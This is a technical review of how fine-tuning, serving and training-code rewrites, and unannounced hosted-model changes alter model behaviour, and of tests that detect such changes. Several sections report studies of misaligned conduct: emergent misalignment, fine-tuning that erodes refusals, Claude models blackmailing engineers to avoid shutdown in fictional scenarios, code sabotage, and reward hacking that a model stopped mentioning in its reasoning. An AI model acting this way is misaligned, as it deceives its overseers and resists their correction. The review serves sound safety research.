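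The way developers usually measure fine-tuning explains why they can miss the change. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) sets out the two quantities involved. Fine-tuning minimises the average loss on the fine-tuning data. Safety researchers measure the attack success rate instead:

attack success rate = number of harmful requests that get an unsafe response / number of harmful requests tested

If the fine-tuning data contains no harmful requests and no refusals, the loss doesn't penalise the model when it stops refusing harmful requests. Accuracy on a test set drawn from the same data doesn't measure this change either. Both can improve while the attack success rate rises.

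Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning can make a model less safe. *When Safety Routing Breaks* argues that it disrupts a mechanism that directs harmful requests towards a refusal, and that developers can restore this mechanism. Other researchers suggest that training for a new task can push a model out of a "safe basin", a region of parameter values within which it stays safe. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that audio models became less likely to refuse harmful requests but could still detect them internally. If the same is true of text models, testing whether a model recognises a harmful request would not show whether it still refuses one.

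Fine-tuning methods that protect a model's refusals may lower the score that developers usually report. *RefusalGuard* reports that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on harmful examples scored 63.5 per cent on GSM8K with its protective method and 72.5 per cent with ordinary LoRA. A developer choosing by accuracy alone would pick ordinary LoRA, which lacks that protection.

### Emergent misalignment

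Fine-tuning can do more than weaken refusals. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training GPT-4o only on insecure computer code led it to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The model suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued that humanity should be eradicated. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reviews later studies that produced the same effect by training models on bad advice, and even on data whose individual examples looked harmless.

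*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduced the effect by fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice. The share of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7 per cent, and the average alignment score fell from 98.7 to 45.2.

Such rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Most studies follow Betley and colleagues in having a second language model, the judge, score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Domingues and colleagues report that Gupta and colleagues got substantially different rates when they scored the same answers with different judges and thresholds. Some studies also used fewer than ten questions. Dickson found that the required answer format had a large effect.

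Gupta and colleagues also point out that the usual rate does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. A damaged model may give dangerous advice simply because it makes more mistakes. But a general loss of ability would probably lower accuracy too, and a developer would notice that. Headline metrics would therefore miss emergent misalignment only if ability stayed about level. The experiment on warmth measured both conduct and ability, so it is clearer evidence that standard scores can miss a change in conduct.

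Domingues and colleagues designed the EMERGE benchmark to separate these effects. It compares each model before and after fine-tuning on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. It excludes items on the same subject as the training data, since a model trained on bad medical advice can be expected to give more of it. It also measures ability, coherence and refusals separately.

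The researchers applied the benchmark to eight open models and 13 training datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a comparison model on the same prompts with good answers. The comparison models showed almost no misalignment, so the bad answers caused the misalignment seen in the other models, rather than fine-tuning in general. Half of the eight behaviours the benchmark tests involve harmful material that a safe model would refuse to produce, so this result also suggests that harmless fine-tuning does not always make a model unsafe.

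Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours had changed. An earlier study by Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on insecure code tended to make models seek control and violate privacy, whereas fine-tuning on incorrect advice made them recommend harmful actions directly. An overall misalignment rate therefore has the same weakness as overall accuracy, and two updates with equal rates may require quite different precautions. However, Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so some differences between individual models may be due to the random seed.

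The harm also varies by question. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted which questions would get worse answers. They also varied the learning schedule to look for versions that had learned the narrow task equally well but were better aligned, and found no strong examples. In these experiments, choosing a different training run with the same loss was therefore not enough to avoid the problem.

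### When a safety score improves

Adding a test for conduct solves the problem only if a better score reflects better conduct in general. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reproduced emergent misalignment in Llama, then tried to correct it by shifting the model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty. In one version, the score on an honesty test rose to 79.4 per cent, compared with 56.3 per cent for the original model. But 24 per cent of the model's answers to the general questions were still misaligned, compared with none for the original.

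A score can also improve because a model stops revealing what it does. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon about a small training run that did not contribute to any released model. The training in this run also acted on the model's written reasoning. Google looked for reward hacking, which means getting a high score from the grader without doing the task properly. Training that acts on the reasoning can lead a model to stop mentioning such shortcuts, whether or not it stops taking them.

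Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

The 61 per cent drop probably exaggerates the decline in open shortcuts. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, a rise of 26 per cent, the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. The frequency of certain words is evidently a poor measure even of open shortcuts, perhaps because the model discussed each one more briefly. The 26 per cent figure is also indirect, since it is based on features associated with shortcuts rather than confirmed cases.

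Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, which supports the view that pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. A developer who judged the update by reading the model's reasoning would have recorded a large improvement while the behaviour became more common and harder to see.

Training on cases that resemble a test can have a similar result. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to correct a fault that Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of cases on a test that combined scenarios involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

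The researchers generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on responses that avoided the misconduct. This reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. Training on responses that also explained the ethical reasons for the choice reduced it to about 3 per cent, and using a larger set of these responses reduced it to about 1 per cent. But the training did not reduce misaligned behaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations.

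Kutasov and colleagues then trained the model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. This data looked much less like the test and contained about 1/28 as much text, but the model did equally well on the original test and better on the audits. Two versions of the model could therefore have the same low rate of misconduct on the test and behave differently elsewhere.

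Released models provide some further evidence. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the test, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The models also differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training data.

The audits are better evidence because the training data did not imitate them, but they can lose that advantage. Kutasov and colleagues recommend trying remedies until one also works on a held-out test. If developers keep choosing training data by its results on the same audits, good results on them will gradually become less informative, even if no audit example enters the training set.

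A safety test can also become outdated when people start using a model differently. Most of the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of ordinary chat, without the software tools a model uses as an agent. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that this training had been enough for models used mainly for chat but did not prepare models for the blackmail scenarios.

Hubinger and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic met a related problem when they deliberately let a model learn reward hacking on real programming tasks from the company's own training process. The model learned to cheat on the tasks, and then also cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage code, including the study's own code. After standard safety training with chat-like prompts, the model behaved well on chat-like tests, but those tests do not cover programming work, where the sabotage had occurred. Domingues and colleagues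 also cite a study in which some remedies for emergent misalignment produced models that passed the standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt contained certain cues.

Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that a rate of zero on their tests does not rule out harm in scenarios they have not tried, and researchers have continued to find new scenarios where models cause harm. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the original blackmail experiments, describes four more failures in leading models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

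## Rewritten training, serving and product code

A model's behaviour can also change when engineers rewrite the code around it to make it faster or cheaper to run, even though they intend the answers to stay the same. Anthropic has twice published detailed accounts of how such changes went wrong.

### Serving faults in August and September 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and says it applies strict equivalence standards so that users get the same quality from each. The company's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes three faults that made some answers worse despite these standards.

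The first bug began on 5 August 2025. Anthropic was preparing servers for inputs of up to a million tokens, and its routing software mistakenly sent them about 0.8 per cent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4. A routine change on 29 August to how the company spread requests across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16 per cent on 31 August.

Some users were affected much more than others, because once the software had sent a request to the wrong server, it tended to send the follow-up messages there too. About 30 per cent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. On Amazon's cloud service, the share of Sonnet 4 requests sent to the wrong kind of server never exceeded 0.18 per cent.

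Anthropic has not said how much worse the answers to misrouted requests were. If their accuracy fell by 10 points, the average over all requests would have fallen by 0.08 points at first and by 1.6 points at the peak. A test with 1,000 questions could not reliably detect either drop.

The second fault began on 25 August, when a configuration error on servers with Google's chips occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear. Some answers in English contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained syntax errors.

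A code rewrite exposed the third fault. Claude draws each token from a shortlist of the most probable ones, which together usually hold 99 or 99.9 per cent of the probability. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround because the most probable token sometimes disappeared from the list. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens as the most probable. In August 2025, the engineers rewrote this code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding an error in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. That method returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

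The error was hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

The company's benchmarks and safety evaluations missed the problems users were reporting. One reason, according to the postmortem, is that "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025). If a model writes a wrong token halfway through a problem and then corrects itself, the mistake does not lower its score on a test that grades only the final answer.

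Comparing probabilities before and after the rewrite would have been a far more sensitive test. The KL divergence is infinite if the new code gives zero probability to a token that the old code could choose. But the third fault depended on batch size, so this comparison could still have missed it unless it ran under real traffic conditions.

It also mattered where the evaluations ran, because a test that bypasses the routing software cannot detect a routing error, however many questions it has. Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

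As with GPT-4o's sycophancy, users noticed the problem first, but their reports were confusing because each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. When complaints rose on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's routing change. Anthropic opened a formal incident in early September, about four weeks after the first misrouted requests, according to its incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025).

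InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who noted an apparent lack of unit tests (small tests of individual pieces of code) and criticised the plan to rely more on evaluations. His criticism is fair for the third fault, because the list of most probable tokens has one correct value and a program can check the approximate method against it without a benchmark. Such a test would still have to include a batch size that triggers the error, and it would not have found the misrouted requests.

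### Product changes in March and April 2026

Users of Claude Code complained again the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, traces their complaints to three changes in the product. None of them affected the model's parameters or the API, the interface programmers use to send requests directly to the model. A benchmark run through the API would therefore not have detected the problems.

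On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In the company's own tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic therefore knew about the trade-off, but a more precise test would not have shown how much quality users would give up for a shorter wait. Users could change the setting, but most kept the default. Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April after users said they preferred higher quality.

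The second change was meant to save time and money when users returned to a session after more than an hour. The program was supposed to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once, when the session resumed. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn, so Claude had less and less record of why it had made its choices. Users found Claude forgetful and repetitive.

This change had passed code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, so a benchmark that finishes each task without a break would never trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Staff took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

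On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt limiting Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of tests had shown no regression. While investigating the complaints, staff removed lines from the prompt to see the effect of each and used a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the limit on 20 April.

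Anthropic does not report how many evaluations the broader set contained or how noisy they were. Among many tests, some will show a drop by chance, though a drop on the same test for two models is less likely to be due to chance.

The 3 per cent drop measures only the effect of the length limit on one evaluation, so it may seem small beside the complaints. Fortune (2026) reports that a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". The three changes affected different users at different times, and together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

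InfoQ (2026) quotes a user who thought it was deceptive to change the system prompt after publishing benchmark results from an older one. A benchmark score describes a model together with its prompt and settings, so it may no longer apply when any of them changes. Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also plans to gradually release changes that might reduce quality, and to have more of its staff use the same version as the public.

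### The gradient-accumulation error

Developers who rewrite training code usually check the loss curve, which plots the loss during training. This check can miss a fault for years, as it did with an error that developers corrected in 2024.

Training on large batches of examples takes a lot of memory. Gradient accumulation uses less by splitting each batch into mini-batches. The software processes them one at a time, adds up their gradients (the adjustments computed from each one) and then updates the model once. The result should be the same as processing the whole batch together.

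Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024) showed that it often did not. The faulty code calculated the average loss in each mini-batch and then averaged those averages. Suppose one mini-batch has 100 tokens with an average loss of 2, and another has 10 tokens with an average loss of 4:

whole batch: (100 × 2 + 10 × 4) / 110 = 2.18

faulty accumulation: (2 + 4) / 2 = 3.00

Each token in the short mini-batch counts ten times as much as each token in the long one, although every token should count equally. Dividing the summed loss by the number of tokens in the whole batch corrects this.

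Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning software, trained a model with 16 examples per update, split across different numbers of gradient accumulation steps. The loss was always higher with more steps. After the correction, the curves matched. Each curve fell normally on its own, so someone could detect the fault from the loss only by running the same training with and without accumulation. A researcher had noticed the problem in 2021, three years before the correction.

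Unsloth also offers a proof that the faulty loss is always higher when text lengths differ. The proof treats every text as having the same total loss, whatever its length, which makes the loss per token higher in short texts, but this need not be true. If the short mini-batch in the example had an average loss of 1, the faulty loss would be 1.50, lower than the correct 1.91. If its average were 2, both methods would give a loss of 2 at that step, but the faulty one would still weight the tokens wrongly, so the model would generally receive a different update.

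The corrected code made a smaller error by counting too many tokens. A text of 100 tokens gives the model only 99 to predict, because nothing comes before the first. A later change to Hugging Face's widely used training library, *Fix `num_items_in_batch` over-counting for causal LM losses*, corrected the count. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the library still uses the old method of dividing by the number of mini-batches if a programmer's own loss function does not use the token count.

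### BLOOM-176B: a fault that the loss curve missed

*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a fault that did not show in the loss curve. It occurred in 2022 during the training of BLOOM-176B, an open language model with 176 billion parameters. The training ran on 384 graphics processors (GPUs) for three and a half months.

The model was too large for one GPU, so the software split most layers across GPUs. It kept full copies of the small LayerNorm layers, which rescale values inside the network, on several GPUs, and these copies had to remain identical. Before each update, the software shrank gradients that were too large, a step called clipping. Because of a bug in DeepSpeed, the library that carried out the updates, the LayerNorm gradients were clipped only on the first GPU. The copies therefore received different updates and gradually diverged.

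Training looked healthy, presumably because each GPU kept using the copy it had been training with. The damage would have appeared when the developers merged the parts into a single file, which they must do before anyone can use the model. They discovered it by luck after ten days, while investigating another error. Jiang and colleagues give inconsistent figures for how long the repair took, ranging from four to 12 days.

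To estimate the harm, they reproduced the bug in a small model. Merging the copies raised the loss on test text by 2.7 per cent after 2,000 training steps and by 4.7 per cent after 4,000. The developers could therefore have detected the fault by measuring the loss, but only on the merged model.

### What a matching loss curve can detect

The most informative comparison is to train with the old and new code from the same parameters, on the same data in the same order, and compare the loss at every step. If the losses differ by more than they do between repeated runs of the old code, something has changed. This can reveal a wrong learning rate, a different order of examples and, in most batches, a gradient-accumulation error.

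Checking only that the loss falls steadily is much weaker. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Plumbline*, tested the code for training five recent open models at Amazon. They found 61 faults, of which 32 were silent, meaning that training continued without an error message while the loss fell. At least 16 of the silent faults were in runs that had passed a check for stable training. These are four of the silent faults:

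| Fault | Effect | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| The loss left out the token that ends a reply | The model did not learn when to stop | Fell as usual |
| The software rounded away small updates | 92 per cent of sampled parameters that should have changed stayed the same | Looked normal |
| The software loaded some square tables of parameters with rows and columns swapped | Training started from the wrong model | Started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, then fell |
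| The software lost its count of training steps when a run resumed | Later updates had the wrong size | Differed by up to 3.7 per cent from an uninterrupted run |

A comparison with a correct run would have exposed the last two faults. Repeated uninterrupted runs differed by at most 0.02 per cent, so the 3.7 per cent difference after the step count was lost was too large to be noise. The first fault is harder to find because a loss that leaves out a token does not measure how well the model predicts that token.

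Even if the old and new code produce perfectly matching results, both may contain the same error, for example in accumulation. The match also doesn't cover what happens after the software calculates the loss, such as saving, merging or exporting the model.

*AdNanny* (2026), an account of a language model for advertising tasks, compares a rewritten version of the DeepSeek model and its training code with a reference version. The developers matched individual operations and settings, then found that scores on the programming test HumanEval and on MMLU differed by less than one point. The loss also matched when they trained a different model, Mistral, but for DeepSeek itself they report only that the loss fell steadily. They concluded that their methods for splitting the model, converting its files and updating its parameters had introduced no hidden regressions.

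The scores are evidence against a large fault in the code that runs the model, but they are much weaker evidence about the training code. BLOOM's fault was in the software that updated the parameters, and the loss of the model with swapped rows and columns also fell steadily.

### Identical outputs, bit for bit

A stricter test requires the new code to produce the same numbers as the old code, bit for bit. It needs no margin and can detect changes far too small to affect a score.

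Correct code often fails this test because computers round after each addition. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Any rewrite that changes the order of a sum can therefore change the answer slightly.

Thinking Machines found that such differences in language-model servers come from changes in batch size. When a batch is small, the code may split each long sum among several processor cores to keep them busy, which changes the order of addition. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, so the differences seem random to each user. Engineers often attribute them instead to cores finishing their parts of a sum in an unpredictable order, but a server that processes exactly the same batch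 twice gets exactly the same numbers.

Deterministic inference keeps the order of additions fixed. This is hardest to do for attention, the operation through which a model uses earlier tokens. Standard code splits this work into as many pieces as are needed to keep the processor's cores busy. Thinking Machines instead set a fixed length for each piece, so the order no longer depends on the other requests.

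The deterministic code was moderately slower. On one GPU, 1,000 requests to a model with 8 billion parameters took 26 seconds with the standard code, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how another serving program, SGLang, adopted the method.

If the code is deterministic, repeated runs of the old version on the same hardware give identical results, so any difference that appears after the update must come from the update. But two different deterministic programs can still give different results, and even the same program may give different numbers on another type of GPU or with a new version of a software library. A difference therefore doesn't prove that the new code is wrong. Even if every comparison matches, the two versions may still differ on inputs that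 the engineers didn't try.

Engineers can make two programs give identical results by controlling the order of addition in both. In reinforcement learning, serving code generates a model's answers and training code learns from them, so rounding differences between the two can disrupt training. In one of Thinking Machines' experiments, the reward collapsed partway through training when these differences were left uncorrected. Training was stable when the two programs gave identical results, with zero KL divergence between them. It was also stable when the results differed but a standard statistical correction was applied.

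For some steps, rounding is not a problem. Wen and colleagues train a model for one step with the learning rate set to zero, which should change nothing, then export it and require every parameter to equal the original. Where rounding matters, they compare the gradient g from the code under test with the gradient g₀ from a slower, more precise reference program:

s = ‖g − g₀‖ / ‖g₀‖

Here ‖·‖ is the length of a vector, so s is the size of the error relative to the reference gradient. The limit is four times the noise, which is estimated from repeated runs or from the effect of lower precision, whichever is larger. The limit narrowly separated runs with no known fault, which reached at most 3.44 times the noise, from faulty steps that failed the check, which reached at least 4.35 times.

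This method needs a trusted reference, which one of the five models lacked. To save time, the test uses only a model's first few layers and a single training step, so it can miss faults that build up over a long run. *TTrace* (2025) similarly compares training on many GPUs with a trusted run. It detected all 11 silent bugs that its developers had collected from the records of two Nvidia-related libraries, and three new ones.

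### Checking rules during training

Another approach is to monitor training for violations of invariants, which are rules that should always hold. The rule that copies of the same layer on different GPUs must be identical would have exposed the BLOOM fault.

Writing these rules by hand would be slow, so Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck, a tool that infers them from example programs that work correctly. It records what the programs do, looks for relationships that always hold, and works out when each one applies. For instance, the rule about identical copies must not apply to layers that the software splits by design.

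Jiang and colleagues tested TrainCheck on 20 real faults they had reproduced. It detected 18 of them within one training step of the fault taking effect. Monitors that looked for unusual loss, accuracy or gradient size found only two, both in models that had stopped learning entirely. In the reproduced BLOOM fault, clipping began at the second step and TrainCheck detected the problem at the third. The rule requires the copies to be exactly equal.

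TrainCheck usually slowed training by less than 2 per cent, although one very small model took 1.6 times as long. Six example programs produced about 3,000 rules, too many to check, so Jiang and colleagues kept the 100 or so that covered the most important and least tested functions. The false-positive rate stayed below 2 per cent when they used five or six similar example programs. Developers may still have to sort through many false alarms. In one investigation, 52 of the 100 violations TrainCheck reported were real.

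The tool monitors only Python code and does not work with some methods of compiling that code for speed. It stores a short fingerprint of each set of numbers instead of the numbers themselves, so it can detect that two copies differ, but not by how much. One of the two faults it missed made training stop too early, although each step was correct.

Rules learned from examples also cannot cover a feature that no example uses. Wen and colleagues add that when software first supports a new type of model, all its runs use the same new code, so comparing those runs with each other can miss an error in that code. They take their references from the model's official release.

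Testing a model's code before training would not replace these checks. *torchtest2* (2026), which introduces a tool for such tests, examined 18 silent errors from TrainCheck's public collection. The tool could not detect 15 of them because they were outside the model's code, for instance in the training loop, data loading or communication between GPUs.

### Proving that two programs are equivalent

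A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, including those no test has tried. *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) uses such proofs to verify plans that divide a model's training among many GPUs. If f is the model as its developers define it, as if it ran on one enormous processor, and g is the version divided among GPUs, the proof must show strict equivalence, g(x) = f(x) for every input x.

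TrainVerify represents both versions as graphs of mathematical operations, with symbols in place of numbers, and divides the graphs into stages. For each stage, it proves that the pieces on different GPUs give the original result when added together or joined end to end, or that each piece is an identical copy of that result. To keep the calculation manageable, it uses much smaller tables of numbers and relies on a proof that the result also holds at full size.

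Lu and colleagues used this method to verify training plans for Llama 3 (405 billion parameters) and DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion). Verifying the largest models' plans took up to half a day.

Lu and colleagues compare two arrangements of the same calculation, so their method can match them piece by piece using algebra. Eleftheriadis and colleagues compared networks with different parameters, so their solver had to search for any input on which the outputs differed, and it could not handle even ordinary networks for recognising digits. Proof is therefore feasible for some rewritten code at a scale where it is not feasible for retrained or compressed models.

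Checking only the code that runs a finished model can be much faster. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (2025) introduces Scalify, which verified Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters in 2 minutes and 37 seconds on an ordinary six-core processor. The paper reports that TrainVerify takes days for the same model, which contradicts Lu and colleagues' figure. The Scalify and TrainVerify times are not directly comparable anyway, because a training plan also includes calculating gradients and updating parameters. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) addresses a different kind of rewrite, in which engineers implement the same model in two software frameworks.

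TrainVerify's proofs assume exact arithmetic. This prevents false alarms from rounding, but the proofs cannot detect numerical faults, such as updates that disappear because the numbers have too few digits. They also do not cover the compiler, the code for individual operations or the software that carries data between GPUs. A similar proof for Anthropic's serving code would not have covered the compiler error behind its faulty token selection, because that error arose after the stage that the proof examines. It also would not have covered the routing mistake or the deleted reasoning, which were in other software.

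A proof also depends on how f is defined. For code with the gradient-accumulation error, the proof would fail if f specifies the loss over the whole batch, but it would succeed if f contains the same error, because the two versions would then be equivalent.

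## Hosted models that change without notice: tests on output distributions

Customers who use a model over the internet have to send it prompts and compare the answers with earlier ones to find out whether it has changed. The most obvious way is to repeat a benchmark, though the score can hide or exaggerate a change.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. They asked each version whether 1,000 numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent, which is about the level of guessing because half the numbers were prime.

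The first version of their paper had used 500 prime numbers and no composite (non-prime) ones. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that accuracy on that test fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a change in the model's default answer would look like a loss of ability on such a test. They tried 500 composite numbers and concluded that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", so neither version had much ability to tell the two apart.

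The revised test supports Narayanan and Kapoor about the June version, which got 99.8 per cent of the composites right but only 2.4 per cent of the primes. But the March version got 70.4 per cent of the composites right as well as 97.6 per cent of the primes, so it was not just guessing "prime". The two teams probably disagree because they chose different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, which are easier to recognise as composite and make up about 95 per cent of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000.

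The June version had also stopped showing its working. Although the prompt told the model to think step by step, its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. Without that instruction, the March version scored only 59.6 per cent and the June version 51.0, so most of the drop in accuracy was associated with the missing working. The June version might still have been able to work through the steps if prompted differently. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this is of little help to customers whose software relies on the old prompt.

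The results for primes and composites also make it possible to calculate the score for any mix of the two:

| Share of primes in the test (%) | March accuracy (%) | June accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (first version of the paper) | 97.6 | 2.4 |
| 50 (revised version) | 84.0 | 51.1 |
| 24 (calculated) | 77 | 77 |
| 11 (calculated; the natural share between 1,000 and 20,000) | 73 | 89 |

The same update could therefore look like a collapse or an improvement, depending on the share of primes in the test. If 24 per cent of the numbers had been prime, accuracy would not have changed, although at least 45 per cent of the results would have flipped.

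Other changes in the study do not depend on such a mix. GPT-4's score on medical exam questions fell only from 86.6 to 82.1 per cent, but the share of opinion-survey questions it answered fell from 97.6 to 23.4 per cent.

### Model equality testing

A customer can avoid grading altogether by testing whether two sets of answers come from the same output distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed such a test for hosted models. The auditor collects answers from a trusted reference, such as a local copy of an open model, and from the service under test. To check for changes over time, the auditor can use earlier answers from the same service as the reference. If P is the reference distribution and Q is the service's, the null hypothesis is:

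H₀: P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every test prompt x and every answer y

The test measures the distance between the distributions by their maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If the two models are the same, an answer from one should resemble an answer from the other as closely as two answers from the same model resemble each other. Gao and colleagues measure the similarity k of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token. For each prompt, the distance is:

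MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are separate answers from the reference, z and z′ are separate answers from the service, and E is the average over all such pairs. Suppose each answer is a single token, "yes" or "no", and "yes" makes up 90 per cent of the reference's answers and 60 per cent of the service's. Two reference answers match 82 per cent of the time, two service answers 52 per cent, and one of each 58 per cent. The MMD is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18. It would be zero if the distributions were the same. The auditor can shuffle the answers between the two groups, as Xu and Wu did, to find out how large a value chance alone could produce.

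The MMD used here compares only how often each token appears at each position, so it can be zero even when the distributions differ. Suppose one model answers two questions with "yes, yes" or "no, no" equally often, and another answers with "yes, no" or "no, yes" equally often. The MMD is zero, although the models never give the same pair of answers. Gao and colleagues accept this weakness because measures that can detect every difference need many more samples.

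The method was tested on five open models, using 25 prompts that asked for a continuation of a Wikipedia passage and ten answers to each prompt. The changes to the models included quantization and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text. The median power, or chance of detecting the change, was 77.4 per cent. Power was much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. The test also detected light fine-tuning on computer code more than half the time, although the prompts had nothing to do with code.

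In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints through which nine companies offered four Llama models. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's released parameters, even though the auditors accepted a match with either the 32-bit or the 16-bit version. Chance would explain few if any of the 11 differences, because the auditors used a strict significance level. The most expensive audit cost less than a dollar for each set of prompts.

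The 11 services may not have secretly substituted another model, because compression, a watermark or a wrongly implemented sampling setting could also change the distribution. But some differences were large. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

On a programming test, distance only moderately predicted the accuracy gap between pairs of services, explaining about 39 per cent of its variation (R² = 0.392). Some pairs were far apart but had similar scores, often because both services got nearly every problem wrong in different ways, for example when one produced faulty code and the other produced nonsense.

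### Log-probability tracking

Model equality testing needs hundreds of answers, which makes it expensive to repeat every hour for many services. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a much cheaper method for services that report the logarithms of their token probabilities. It works as follows:

1. The auditor sends a very short prompt, the single letter "x", and asks for one token of output along with the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. Services usually return between five and 20.
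2. The auditor repeats the request several times, because rounding makes the numbers vary slightly even when the model has not changed.
3. Later, the auditor collects a second group of responses. If a token is missing from one response's list, the auditor gives it the lowest log-probability on that list, since its true value cannot be higher.
4. For each token i, the auditor calculates the average log-probability in the first group, aᵢ, and in the second, bᵢ. The test statistic is the average absolute difference over all n tokens:

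S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

5. The auditor shuffles the responses in the same way. If few of the shuffles give an S as large as the real one, the service has probably changed.

If the averages for three tokens move from −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 to −0.6, −1.0 and −3.3, S is (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3)/3 = 0.2. Whether that is unusual depends on how much the service normally varies.

The log-probabilities of a single token can be enough to detect a change, because fine-tuning or compression usually alters parameters throughout the model, which slightly shifts the probabilities even on an unrelated prompt. Log-probabilities show these small shifts directly, whereas a sampled token shows only which option the model produced.

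Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 copies of five small open models, which they had altered by fine-tuning, removing some parameters or adding random noise. The changes ranged from barely measurable to severe. They compared the method with model equality testing and with a detector that used 100 algebra questions from MMLU. The area under the curve is the chance that a detector gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

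| Method | Area under the curve | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| MMLU algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The top two methods differ much more clearly in cost than in accuracy. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for their accuracy overlap, at 0.864 to 0.958 for log-probability tracking and 0.802 to 0.944 for the algebra questions.

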